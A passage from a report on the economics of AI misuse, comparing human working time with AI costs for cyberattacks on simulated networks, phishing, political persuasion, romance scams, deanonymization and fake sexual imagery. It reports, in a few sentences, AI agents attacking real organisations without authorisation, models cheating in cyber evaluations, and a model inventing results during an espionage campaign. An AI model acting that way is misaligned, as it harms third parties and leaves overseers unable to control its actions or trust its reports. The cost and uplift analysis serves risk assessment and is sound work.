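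*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) finds a far slower decline. Quality-adjusted posted prices across 86 providers fell by about half in a year, but the price buyers paid per completed task stopped falling, because reasoning models' token use grew faster than token prices fell. Both this and Roodman and Bye's result may be consistent, since Roodman and Bye track the cheapest model that reaches a fixed score. An offender with one fixed task can stay with that model, which makes Roodman and Bye's figure more relevant here, though an offender who keeps switching to the newest model may save nothing.

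A particular harmful task may still not follow the average. The 13-fold figure comes only from mathematics, science and games, and even there the fall ranged from 7-fold a year on some game puzzles to 19-fold on some mathematics. Many of the savings come from distilled models, small ones that developers train to imitate larger ones. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* warns that these do disproportionately well on benchmarks and seem more brittle in general. A brittle model may answer an exam question as well as a large one but do worse with a suspicious victim or an unfamiliar computer network. The cheapest capable model may also refuse to help with a harmful task.

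In Ord's models, lower prices also do little to bring longer tasks within reach. Redwood Research estimates that an attempt costs 3% of what a person costs. At that price, the half-life model makes retrying cheaper than a person for tasks up to about 5 half-lives long. A 13-fold fall in price over a year raises this limit to about 9 half-lives, or from about 15 to 37 in the model with slower decay. Time horizons that double every 3.6 months would grow tenfold in the same year, making the longest task within either limit ten times longer. The exact limits lie far beyond the data, but in both models the gain from longer horizons is several times larger than the gain from lower prices.

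### One superhuman skill or many

Some people argue that a single superhuman skill can be enough to cause serious harm. Others reply that serious harm takes many skills at once, so AI's weakest skill limits the harm it can do.

The argument that uneven ability protects against harm is that one weak step can block a whole task. If an AI must complete ten steps and is 99% reliable on nine but 1% reliable on the tenth, it succeeds less than 1% of the time, and improving the other nine barely helps. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) makes a similar point about catastrophes, arguing that evidence for one step does not automatically support the whole pathway. For example, showing that an AI is very good at breaking into computers does not show that it could disable a country.

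AI seldom has to supply every step toward harm. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compares an offender's resources to a ladder and the point at which harm becomes feasible to a gate. A state, a criminal group or a trained scientist already has much of what is needed, and AI adds some of what is missing. A capability becomes dangerous when it makes an obstacle on a credible path to harm easier to overcome.

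If an AI supplies one essential step of a task, it makes the task possible for an expert who lacked only that step, but not for a novice who also lacks another. Average uplift across a group of novices could therefore be close to zero even when a few experts gain everything they were missing. For this reason, CSIS recommends testing novices, experts, organisations and states separately.

A strong skill can also make up for a weak one. Chess programs beat the best human players while their judgement of positions was still worse, because they could search so many more moves. A fraudster whose AI is a mediocre judge of character can similarly compensate by contacting a thousand times as many people. This works where attempts are cheap and failures go unpunished, but not where one mistake raises the alarm.

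Losing control of AI also doesn't require it to be better than people at everything. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that more limited systems can be hard to control if people deploy them widely enough or connect them to important decisions. Still, the many-skills argument is stronger for loss of control than for misuse, because an AI acting against its operators has no willing accomplice to do the steps it can't. It would have to get people to do those steps by paying or deceiving them, which takes further skills.

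The many-skills argument is right that most serious harms require many abilities and resources, but wrong that one AI must have them all. A model's weakest skill is reassuring only if likely offenders also lack that skill and can't work around it. Some of the most dependable barriers are resources rather than skills. As CSIS notes, a model may explain uranium enrichment without supplying centrifuges or fissile material. A better score or a lower price per token wouldn't change that.

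## Cyberattacks: what the measurements show

Hacking is the harmful activity for which human working time and AI costs are easiest to compare. Evaluators have timed security professionals on many of the tasks they give to AI agents, and software can usually check whether an attempt worked. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) suggests that AI may have some of its largest and earliest effects on hacking, because the work is entirely digital and the feedback loop between training a model and using it is tight.

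### Time horizons for hacking

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports 80% time horizons for AISI's suite of hacking exercises. AISI timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. With a cap of 2.5 million tokens per task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes.

In February 2026, AISI estimated that these horizons double every 4.7 months, down from its November 2025 estimate of 8 months. Leaving out any one model keeps the newer estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months, and AISI gets a similar 4.2 months from METR's software tasks.

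Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview then completed all six of the suite's tasks that take an expert more than eight hours, on every attempt and within the token cap. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, and on the sixth once AISI removed the cap. The longest task takes 12 hours, so the tasks are too short to show where either model would start to fail. AISI also has few measured human times for those six tasks.

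Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, made a separate estimate in 2026 by applying METR's method with the help of ten security professionals, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Lyptus used seven existing benchmarks and a new set of 291 tasks, with times calibrated by the professionals (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 452*). Lyptus found that the 50% horizon had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024. GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 had horizons of just over 3 hours with two million tokens per task. When Lyptus reran failed tasks with more tokens, the horizon rose to about 10 hours.

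The two studies agree much more closely on growth rates than on horizons. Peters (2025), in *Extending cyber task horizons*, recalls finding a doubling time of about five months in June 2025, close to Lyptus's figure, but a 50% horizon of only six minutes for the best models of the time. Going from six minutes to three hours by February 2026 would take almost five doublings in eight months, or one every seven weeks. Neither study found growth nearly that fast, so much of the gap probably comes from differences in measurement. Peters gave each model only one attempt at each task. In comments on the original write-up, *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (2025), Peters also agreed that the human times from one benchmark were not comparable with the others and may have lowered the result.

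| Study | Model | Success rate | Tokens per task | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peters | Best models of June 2025 | 50% | One attempt | 6 minutes |
| AISI | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 2.5 million | 16 minutes |
| AISI | A recent frontier model | 80% | 2.5 million | 40 minutes |
| AISI | The same model | 80% | 50 million | 4 hours |
| Lyptus | GPT-5.3 Codex and Opus 4.6 | 50% | 2 million | About 3 hours |
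| Lyptus | Failed tasks rerun | 50% | More than 2 million | About 10 hours |

Anyone comparing hacking with another harmful activity would have to match the success rate, the token budget and the source of the human times.

### Attacks on simulated networks

A real intrusion combines many steps. AISI tests this with cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks that an agent attacks after being given initial access. One range is The Last Ones, the 20-hour attack from AISI's token-budget study. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, it has 32 steps across about 20 machines. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. A later version of the model completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10.

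These results allow a rough test of the human-time anchor within hacking. If Mythos Preview would succeed on 98% of 12-hour exercises like those in AISI's suite, then with METR's typical slope of 0.6 it should complete about 97% of 20-hour tasks. It completed The Last Ones, a range estimated to take a person 20 hours, in only 60% of attempts, even with 40 times as many tokens. The comparison is limited to one network and ten attempts, and the 20 hours are an estimate, but the shortfall is large. A likely reason is that a range requires sustained planning across linked steps, while the exercises are self-contained. Human time seems to predict success better within each kind of test than between them.

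AISI has since built harder ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government's cyber defence body. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, and its builders did not plant an attack route in it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models solved the range in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it.

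GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, the fastest of which took 5 hours 18 minutes and an estimated $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). A setup error gave the model a head start, which makes the result somewhat less impressive, though it is unclear by how much. AISI had also turned off the public version's safeguards.

### What an attack costs

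Twenty hours of an expert's time would cost $3,000 at the $150 an hour that METR assumed in its NanoGPT study. A run of 100 million tokens on one of AISI's ranges cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6. But no model before Mythos Preview had completed the whole attack in The Last Ones, so the two Opus models' cost per completed attack was infinite.

If a model that succeeds six times in ten also cost $85 per run, each success would cost about $142 and the efficiency ratio would be about 21. The models that can finish the range may well cost more than Opus did, but they would have to cost about 21 times as much before hiring the expert became cheaper.

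Zero Energy is a stronger example of the same point. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run cost $50, which would pay an expert for 20 minutes, and it is hard to believe that anyone could take over AISI's hardest network in that time. Slower runs presumably cost more, but even several times $50 would be little. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Full attacks on this network went from impossible to cheap without an expensive stage in between, as Cunningham's claim about agents' costs would predict.

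Single exercises are cheaper still. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that an attempt capped at 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Irregular, a company that tests AI models' security skills, worked with AISI on the study and ran its own challenges. It spent less than $1 per attempt on the easier ones, up to $20 on most of the hard ones and nearly $100 on a few.

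AISI and Irregular also found that the cost per success on difficult challenges first falls and then rises as the budget grows. Very short attempts almost never succeed, and very long ones mostly add spending to runs that have already gone wrong. The budget that gives an attacker the lowest cost per success can therefore be well below the budget an evaluator needs to find out what a model can do.

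AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. If cost is proportional to tokens, spending 25 times as much raises the success rate only sixfold, so each success costs about four times as much with the larger budget. An attacker who can retry freely would do better with many short attempts, except on tasks that no short attempt can solve.

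### Novices with chatbots and with agents

Experts could break into weak networks before AI, so much of the risk depends on who else can now do it. AISI commissioned RAND, a US research organisation, to test this in a randomised trial. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial. Between September 2025 and January 2026, the researchers gave 157 people security challenges that formed three chains, each representing an attack from start to finish. Half of the participants could use AI models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

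Almost nobody finished the more difficult chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among people with technical backgrounds, but the uplift estimates were generally not statistically significant. Novices gained most on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues interpret this as AI helping novices get started, through some mix of basic skills and motivation. Among participants who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times as fast, but these differences were also not significant.

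A trial of this size could easily miss a real effect. If half of the participants were novices, the groups with and without AI would each have had about 39 of them. With completion rates near 50%, chance alone could produce a difference of about 20 points. Refusals also hindered participants with AI. Half of them had at least one request refused, and 40% of that half needed three or more follow-ups.

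The follow-up study, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), had a much clearer result. The researchers gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Sonnet and Opus 4.6. It solved each challenge in under an hour, and all of them together cost less than $20. The human participants had been given eight hours. The researchers put no meaningful knowledge of hacking in their prompts and intervened only when a process got stuck.

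No novices took part in the second study. Its title rests on an inference from how little the researchers had to contribute, which seems sound for these exercises. It is less clear how much of the improvement came from better models and how much from using an agent instead of a chatbot. In one successful attempt, a model benefited from progress that a different model had left on the target system.

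An expert's working time would not have predicted this change, because both studies used the same challenges and an expert would presumably have needed just as long for them in 2026 as in 2025. With a chatbot, the person still had to carry out the attack, and that was the step that held most novices back. The agent took over that step. Evaluators who want to know when novices become dangerous should therefore ask which parts of the work the person still has to do.

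### How soon open models catch up

A company that runs a closed model can monitor its users, ban them or withdraw the model. Developers lose this control with open-weight models, because anyone can download the parameters, remove the safeguards and run copies privately. Defenders can therefore use the time before open models match closed ones to prepare.

AISI put that delay at 4 to 7 months in the summer of 2026, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2, an open model released in June, did about as well on hacking exercises as the best closed models from February. This held at all four of AISI's difficulty levels, which range from tasks for people with little security knowledge to tasks for experts with ten years' experience. On the simulated networks, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which came out in November 2025. AISI treats this result as weaker evidence because it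 has few simulated networks to test on. Lyptus found a similar delay of 5.7 months for the earlier GLM-5.

The open models were also much cheaper. The comparison below covers only tasks that both models in a pair solved every time.

| Closed model | Cost per task | Open model | Cost per task | Months between releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | $15.17 | GLM-5.2 | $6.12 | 4 |
| Opus 4.5 | $12.50 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | $0.28 | 5 |

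The first pair implies that the cost of a hacking task falls about 15-fold a year, close to Epoch AI's general estimate of 13-fold. The second implies a fall of several thousandfold, which could not continue for long. AISI used advertised prices, and DeepSeek's may be unusually low. Even at the slower rate, an attack that already costs $50 would become almost free within a year or two of an open model being able to do it.

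The delay can be longer on the most serious steps than it is on average. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by AISI and its US counterpart, tested an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones once in ten attempts and reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading US models. It scored 32% on 41 recent flaws in browser software, ahead of GLM-5.2's 24%. But it never reached the most severe outcome, in which an attacker can run any code on the target. The leading models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

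Moonshot has since narrowed that gap. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares the two models on three new ranges with stronger security than the older ones. Mythos 5 dates from June 2026, and Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, so open models still trail closed ones by about five months, but anyone can now use a more capable model. Neither model completed AISI's hardest range. If the lag stays the same, an open model could match GPT-6 Astra's performance on Zero Energy in the first half of 2027.

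### What the tests leave out

AISI's ranges begin after the attacker has got into the network. Leaving out the break-in may not matter much for many criminals, because other criminals supply the access. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), which draws on investigations of real breaches, describes groups that break in and then pass the access to partners who carry out attacks such as ransomware. The median time between break-in and handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. An earlier compromise led to 30% of ransomware attacks, double the share in 2024. An AI agent that is useful only inside a network could fit into this division of labour immediately.

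The lack of active defenders matters more. On AISI's older ranges, nobody responds to intrusions, and setting off an alarm has no penalty. Thesis9 notes that no security team was watching Zero Energy either. If defenders had a 5% chance of noticing each step of a 32-step attack like The Last Ones, the attacker would get through unnoticed 19% of the time. That figure would be 3% with a 10% chance of detection per step, and 72% with a 1% chance.

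A 19% success rate at less than $100 per run would suit a criminal willing to rob any company, but not a spy who needs access to one particular network. The tests are therefore better evidence about the risk of indiscriminate crime than about the risk to a closely monitored target.

Live defenders also force an attacker to react quickly, which was a weakness of at least one model from earlier in 2026. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.4-Thinking Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that the model performed strongly on individual steps but worse when it had to make decisions quickly. Newer models may have improved at this. Sperisen and colleagues call for tests with live defenders, but warn that these cost much more to build and that the results depend on how good the defenders are. AISI has said it is adding active defences to its ranges.

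Some successes may also overstate a model's skill. In July 2026, AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that exploits a flaw in a test may not have the skill the test is meant to measure. However, a real attacker can use any shortcut available in a real network.

None of these tests covers what happens after the intrusion, when a criminal still has to choose which data or systems are worth a ransom, negotiate, and collect the money. The whole crime therefore costs more than the $50 attack on the network.

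### What defenders gain

System owners can use the same AI skills as attackers to find weaknesses first. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, written with the NCSC, describes using AI to harden systems and improve threat detection. Developers can also give defenders better access to models than everyone else. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* describes two levels of access for approved users, one to general models for work such as reviewing code and checking fixes, and one to models trained specially for security research.

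Such a head start helps only if defenders use it to fix weaknesses. A company with modern software and a security team can find and repair many of its weaknesses in five months, but a hospital running equipment that its maker no longer updates may learn about the same weaknesses and be unable to do much about them. Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams* reports that the NCSC's practical advice includes replacing or isolating old systems and tightening control over who can log in, and that its guidance warns that AI will increasingly expose poorly secured systems. After the Zero Energy result, the NCSC said organisations must reassess their resilience now (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

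Researchers disagree about whether AI will help attackers or defenders more overall. Lohn's 2025 review collected nine arguments for each side. AISI's ranges and RAND's challenges measure only attacks, so they cannot show which side will gain more.

### What has happened outside the tests

*Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports that until 2025, criminals and spies mostly used language models as assistants to write better phishing messages, program malware faster, translate text and research targets. In a later espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed, a model did much more of the work, but it overstated its findings and invented results, so people had to check them.

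AISI's exercises leave out the cost of that checking because they tell an agent when it has succeeded, whereas the spies had to find out for themselves whether a stolen password was real. An hour of checking by an expert at $150 would cost three times as much as GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest attack on Zero Energy. Until models report their own results more reliably, real attacks may therefore have a much lower efficiency ratio than the tests suggest.

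Google has since disrupted what Expert Insights calls the first campaign to use an AI-developed zero-day exploit, which attacks a flaw the software's maker does not yet know about. Most observed use is more routine. The security company Rapid7 finds that attackers are using AI to speed up phishing, research and scripting, without inventing new kinds of attack.

AI agents have also attacked real targets without being asked to. In 2026, AISI disclosed that agents in a routine cyber evaluation had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI later investigated why Mythos 5 had pursued an attack through a software supplier. In simulations, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra took unauthorised action of this kind more often than earlier OpenAI models. If an agent can attack a network for $50 on a criminal's instructions, the same attack would cost no more if the agent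 started it on its own.

These incidents broadly followed the order of how long the work takes a person. Attackers used AI to write convincing messages, which takes a person minutes, before they used it for intrusions that take days. The models' skill at writing and the little harm a failed message does to an attacker probably outweighed speed of feedback, which alone would have put intrusions first. The record covers only attacks that someone detected and disclosed, so AI-run intrusions could have begun earlier than it suggests.

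## Fraud, persuasion and identifying people: short tasks repeated many times

A person can produce a scam email, a political chat or a fake photograph in minutes or hours, so each one counts as an easy task under the human-time anchor. The total harm depends on how often someone can afford to repeat the task. AI has made the repeated part very cheap, but most of these activities also include a bottleneck step that AI does not make cheaper.

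The table gives rough efficiency ratios for the part that AI takes over, with human time priced at $34.55 an hour, the average US wage in January 2024. The ten minutes for a political chat and the two hours for identifying someone are assumptions.

| Activity | Human time | AI cost | Efficiency ratio | Bottleneck step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted phishing email | 34 minutes | 5 cents | About 390, or 31 if a person checks each email | Turning a click into money |
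| Political chat with a voter | 10 minutes | 5 cents | About 115 | Getting the voter to talk |
| A week of romance-scam messages | 1¾ hours | Roughly $2.10 to $3.50 | 17 to 29, but below 1 for trafficked workers | Taking the money |
| Identifying an anonymous user | 2 hours | $1 to $4 | 17 to 69 | Confirming the match |

### Targeted phishing

Phishing emails trick people into opening a harmful link or giving away information, and targeted ones use details about the recipient. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment that sent test emails to 101 people recruited around universities, who had signed up expecting targeted marketing and were randomly split into four groups. The share of people who clicked was 12% for ordinary phishing, 54% for emails written by human experts,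 54% for emails written by AI, and 56% for AI emails that a person could edit.

The tie between AI and the experts is weaker evidence than it looks. The trial had about 25 people in each group, so it could easily have missed a real difference of 20 points. The experts also wrote a single email for their whole group, while the AI wrote a separate one for each recipient.

To compare costs, Heiding and colleagues manually researched four targets and wrote to them, which took about 34 minutes per target, or about $19 at the average US wage. An AI email cost four cents in model fees and one cent to deliver, so the efficiency ratio is about 390. But their profit estimates also include one minute of human time for each AI email, which costs more than ten times as much as the AI and cuts the ratio to 31.

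Heiding and colleagues did not measure how many people who clicked would have lost money. They assumed that 2.35% of clicks lead to a payment, a rate taken from legitimate online marketing, and that each payment is $136. On those figures, an email brings in about $1.72 on average before costs. A person writing by hand at a US wage would lose almost $18 per email, while using AI with a minute of checking would make about $1.10. Such a change makes an attack worth repeating, but it depends on the assumed payment rate. At 0.6%, the lowest rate they considered, using AI with checking would lose money too. The estimates also leave out the work of turning a click into money.

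The click rate also varies. In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (2025), Heiding and Lermen sent 268 AI-written emails to 108 older volunteers, and 12 people (11%) clicked. At one click for every 22 emails, each email would earn about 14 cents under the earlier assumptions. That would cover the AI's cost of five cents but not the cost of the minute of checking. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) also cautions that cheaper phishing emails are not always convincing.

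Conversations have become cheap too. Squire (2026), in *I Do Intend to Deliver*, had ten recent models play both sides of 1,200 chats in which a seller demands a delivery fee for goods that never arrive. The chats cost at most $18 in total, or about 2.5 cents per simulated payment. The buyers were models, so the number of payments is not evidence of how people would behave. But at 1.5 cents per chat, a scammer asking for $70 would cover the model's fees if one chat in about 4,700 succeeded.

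Squire did not test the steps around the chat, such as creating marketplace and payment accounts. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) lists access to delivery infrastructure among the remaining limits on automated fraud, along with communication delays and the difficulty of keeping up a realistic persona.

### Persuading voters

Political persuasion has a different bottleneck, which is getting people to listen. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) reports two survey experiments with about 10,400 people. Chatbots changed people's opinions roughly as much as videos of human advocates or real campaign advertisements did. In the first experiment, both the chatbot and the video raised support for an immigration policy by about 13 percentage points immediately, and support was still about 5 points higher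 a month later.

A campaign has to find its audience, whereas people in a survey have already agreed to take part. Chen and colleagues spent $199.74 on Meta advertisements inviting people to talk to a chatbot, and 55 did. Each conversation cost $3.68, including five cents for the AI. If one conversation in 20 changes a voter's mind, each persuaded voter costs $74. Offering people $1 to talk lowered that figure to $53, and recruiting them through a paid survey panel lowered it to $48.

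Chen and colleagues estimate that ordinary video advertising costs $100 per persuaded voter, so the efficiency ratio for the whole activity is between 1.4 and 2.1. If a person needed ten minutes for the same conversation, the ratio for the conversation alone would be about 115. Making the AI free would lower the $74 cost only to $73.

Even the chatbot's small advantage over advertising depends on assuming that its whole effect in a survey would survive in the real world, but only 1% of an advertisement's would. Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts how much of an advertisement's effect would survive, and the answers ranged from 1% to 60%, with a median of 14%. The $100 figure for advertising uses the lowest answer. With the median answer, advertising would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, and the chatbot would cost seven to ten times as much.

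Chatbots also reach few people. Chen and colleagues estimate that showing the Meta advertisement to 130 million American adults would yield about 57,000 votes. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, identifies the cost of getting voters to engage as the main limit on scale. It also describes experiments in three countries in which the effects of AI conversations partly lasted for more than a month, so the larger doubt is about who would choose to have these conversations.

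That limit applies to an outside campaign, which has to pay for each conversation. A company that runs a popular chatbot already has the audience. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate that six leading chatbots had 121 million daily users in March 2025. If one of those companies, or someone who had tampered with its model, wanted to influence users, they could skip the most expensive step, which is reaching people.

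### Romance scams

In a romance-baiting scam, a scammer befriends someone over weeks of messages, then persuades them to put money into a fake investment. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 insiders from scam operations in Southeast Asia, many of them survivors of human trafficking. In one operation of about 300 people, 87% of the staff found victims and won their trust. The other 13% took the money, laundered it and ran the business.

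Gressel and colleagues then tested whether AI could build trust. For a week, 22 volunteers each texted with two partners they believed were human. One was a university employee trained for the study, and the other was an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The agent persuaded 46% of the volunteers, while the human partners persuaded 18%. The volunteers also reported trusting the agent more.

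The sample is small, and another ten volunteers dropped out. The two partners recommended different apps, which could account for some of the gap. The human partners had six hours of training and did this as part of their normal work, so experienced scammers might well have done better. Asking someone to install a free app is also a much smaller request than asking for their savings. The trial is good evidence that a model from early 2025 could keep up a friendship for a week, but not that it would steal more money than a human scammer would.

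Chen and colleagues' chatbot, which ran on similar models, cost about one cent per reply. At that rate, 30 to 50 replies a day would cost roughly $2.10 to $3.50 a week, or more if the model had to reread a long history. The volunteers had to spend at least 15 minutes a day with each partner, or 1.75 hours a week. A worker who cost less than $1.20 to $2 an hour would therefore have been cheaper than the model.

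Insiders also told Gressel and colleagues that trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying for AI, so the efficiency ratio was below 1 at the time, even though the model could do the work. But the interviews about AI date from late 2024 and 2025. If prices fall 13-fold a year, a model that cost ten times as much as a trafficked worker would become cheaper within a year.

All 34 scam insiders interviewed about AI said they used ChatGPT every day, mainly to translate, polish and draft messages. None described a scam in which AI did all of the trust-building. They also said senior staff took over to extract the money, because a mistake at that point could waste weeks of work.

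If all staff cost the same and AI did the work of the lower-level 87% for free, the scam's labour costs would fall by a factor of 7.7. Senior staff probably cost more, so the maximum reduction is smaller.

Moving the money may now be easier than it was for Herley's password thieves, who depended on money mules. In these scams the victim makes the payment, so it looks legitimate to a bank. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (2026) cites a US Senate investigation which found that three large banks behind the payment service Zelle reimbursed victims of such scams only 12% of the time in 2023. A criminal who can persuade victims to pay avoids much of the difficulty of moving the money, which makes cheap persuasion more valuable.

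### Identifying anonymous users

Many people who post under a pseudonym are safe mainly because identifying them would take too much work. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested whether AI removes that protection. They took 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles, then deleted the links and other direct identifiers. An agent with web search identified 226 users correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no answer for almost all of the others.

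Each search cost $1 to $4, or about $1.50 to $6 per correct identification. Lermen and colleagues say the agent did in minutes what could take an investigator hours. They attribute the change to lower cost, since a skilled investigator would recognise the same clues. If an investigator needed two hours per person and succeeded as often as the agent, the efficiency ratio would be between 17 and 69.

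The test was easier than most real cases because people who link to their LinkedIn profiles are not trying to hide. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that such people are much easier to identify than most. They ran a more realistic test on interviews with scientists, which Anthropic had published with identifying details removed. The agent named 11 of 33 scientists, and nine of the names appeared to be right, though the researchers could not fully confirm them.

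A different AI method did much worse at linking accounts the same person had used in separate film forums. When 99% of its matches had to be correct, it found 2.8% of the pairs. The best method without a language model found none.

The last step is to confirm the match. Someone who wants to harass a particular critic can check one name by hand. A government trying to identify 100,000 critics would, at the Hacker News rates, spend $100,000 to $400,000 on searches and get about 67,000 correct names and 7,400 wrong ones. Checking all of them for ten minutes each would cost roughly another $430,000. The need for checking protects people only from offenders who care about accuracy, since a government that didn't mind punishing the wrong people could skip it.

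### Synthetic sexual imagery

"Nudification" apps need only an ordinary photograph of a person to make a fake sexual image, which can harm that person even if everyone who sees it knows it is fake. If an editor needed an hour to make one by hand and an app charged ten cents, the efficiency ratio would be about 350. Fraud requires a victim who responds, and persuasion requires an audience. Almost no difficult step remains after a fake sexual image is made, so a low price leads more directly to harm here than in fraud.

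Official figures measure the scale of fake intimate imagery only indirectly, because they count complaints rather than images. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists more than 75,000 submissions to its Internet Crime Complaint Center about sextortion, in which offenders threaten to publish intimate images. The FBI referred more than 5,700 submissions involving minors to a child-protection organisation. Many of these cases may involve real images, and only 1,764 of the year's extortion complaints of all kinds mentioned AI. But people who never learn that a fake image of them exists cannot report it.

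The European Union has responded with a ban on AI nudification apps, which took effect on 2 December 2026 and covers non-consensual intimate content and child sexual abuse material (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). The ban applies to realistic images, video and audio of identifiable people, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover (Faisal, *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2*, 2026). Companies that sell AI systems in the EU must also build in adequate safeguards against making this material, such as abuse detection (Kitson, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, 2026).

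Nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible in the EU a day after the ban began, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). One day is too soon to judge enforcement. Even a well-enforced ban on providers would do little to stop someone who runs an open-weight model privately, but it could deter people who would use an app and lack the skill or patience to set up a model. Because the images cost almost nothing to make, restricting access to the tools is one of the few ways left to make offending harder.

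### Reported losses

If AI has made fraud much cheaper, we might expect official statistics to show it. Losses reported to the FBI rose 26% in 2025 to $20.9 billion. That year's report, the first with a separate section on AI, counted 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million.

| Type of crime | Reported losses, 2025 | Losses in complaints mentioning AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
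| Investment fraud | $8.65 billion | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | $3.05 billion | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Romance and confidence scams | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |
| Phishing and spoofing | $216 million | $10 million | 4.8% |
| All reported crime | $20.88 billion | $893 million | 4.3% |

These shares are almost certainly too low, because victims often cannot tell that a scammer used AI. The FBI makes this point about investment fraud. In romance scams, AI appears in only 2% of reported losses, although every insider whom Gressel and colleagues asked about AI used it daily. But even an accurate share would not measure the losses that AI caused, because a scammer who translates a message with ChatGPT has not necessarily stolen more money as a result.

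Two estimates of total fraud losses are also incomplete, because neither separates the effect of AI from other causes. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* cites a US Federal Trade Commission estimate that fraud may have cost American consumers as much as $195.9 billion in 2024, after allowing for unreported cases. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026) puts the UK's annual cost of online scams and cyber-enabled fraud at about £14.7 billion.

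Reported losses were growing faster before AI chatbots became common. They grew by 64% in 2021 and 49% in 2022. ChatGPT was released at the end of 2022, and losses have since grown by between 21% and 33% a year. Cryptocurrency, which featured in more than half of the 2025 losses, and the growth of scam compounds are plausible causes that do not depend on AI. Changes in how many victims report fraud could also affect the totals. These are good reasons not to attribute the rise to AI, but they do not rule out an effect, because growth might have slowed further without it.

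The phishing trial also fits poorly with the reported losses. If its click rate and the borrowed conversion rate held everywhere, a criminal could send a million AI-written emails for $50,000 and steal about $1.7 million. About 125 such campaigns would account for all the phishing losses reported to the FBI in 2025. Some phishing losses appear under other types of crime, and many victims never report theirs. Even so, real campaigns probably earn much less per email than the trial implies, since filters block many messages and strangers are harder to fool than volunteers expecting an email.

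AI's clearest effect on fraud so far may be an increase in the number of attempts. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) concludes that Americans probably encountered more investment scams with AI-generated video, images or voices in 2025 than in 2024. It also suggests that exposure to these scams is growing at least as fast as the number that succeed. Cheaper attempts would produce that pattern even if the scams became no more convincing. The FBI's figures stop at the end of 2025, so they do not cover the cheaper models that Squire tested.

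## Biological misuse: expert answers and physical laboratory work

The best AI models answer written questions about virology experiments better than virologists do. But in the largest trial so far, novices with AI were no more likely than novices with only the internet to complete the main laboratory tasks. Deliberately causing an outbreak would take laboratory work as well as knowledge, so the added risk from AI depends on how much its answers help people carry out experiments successfully.

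### Written tests

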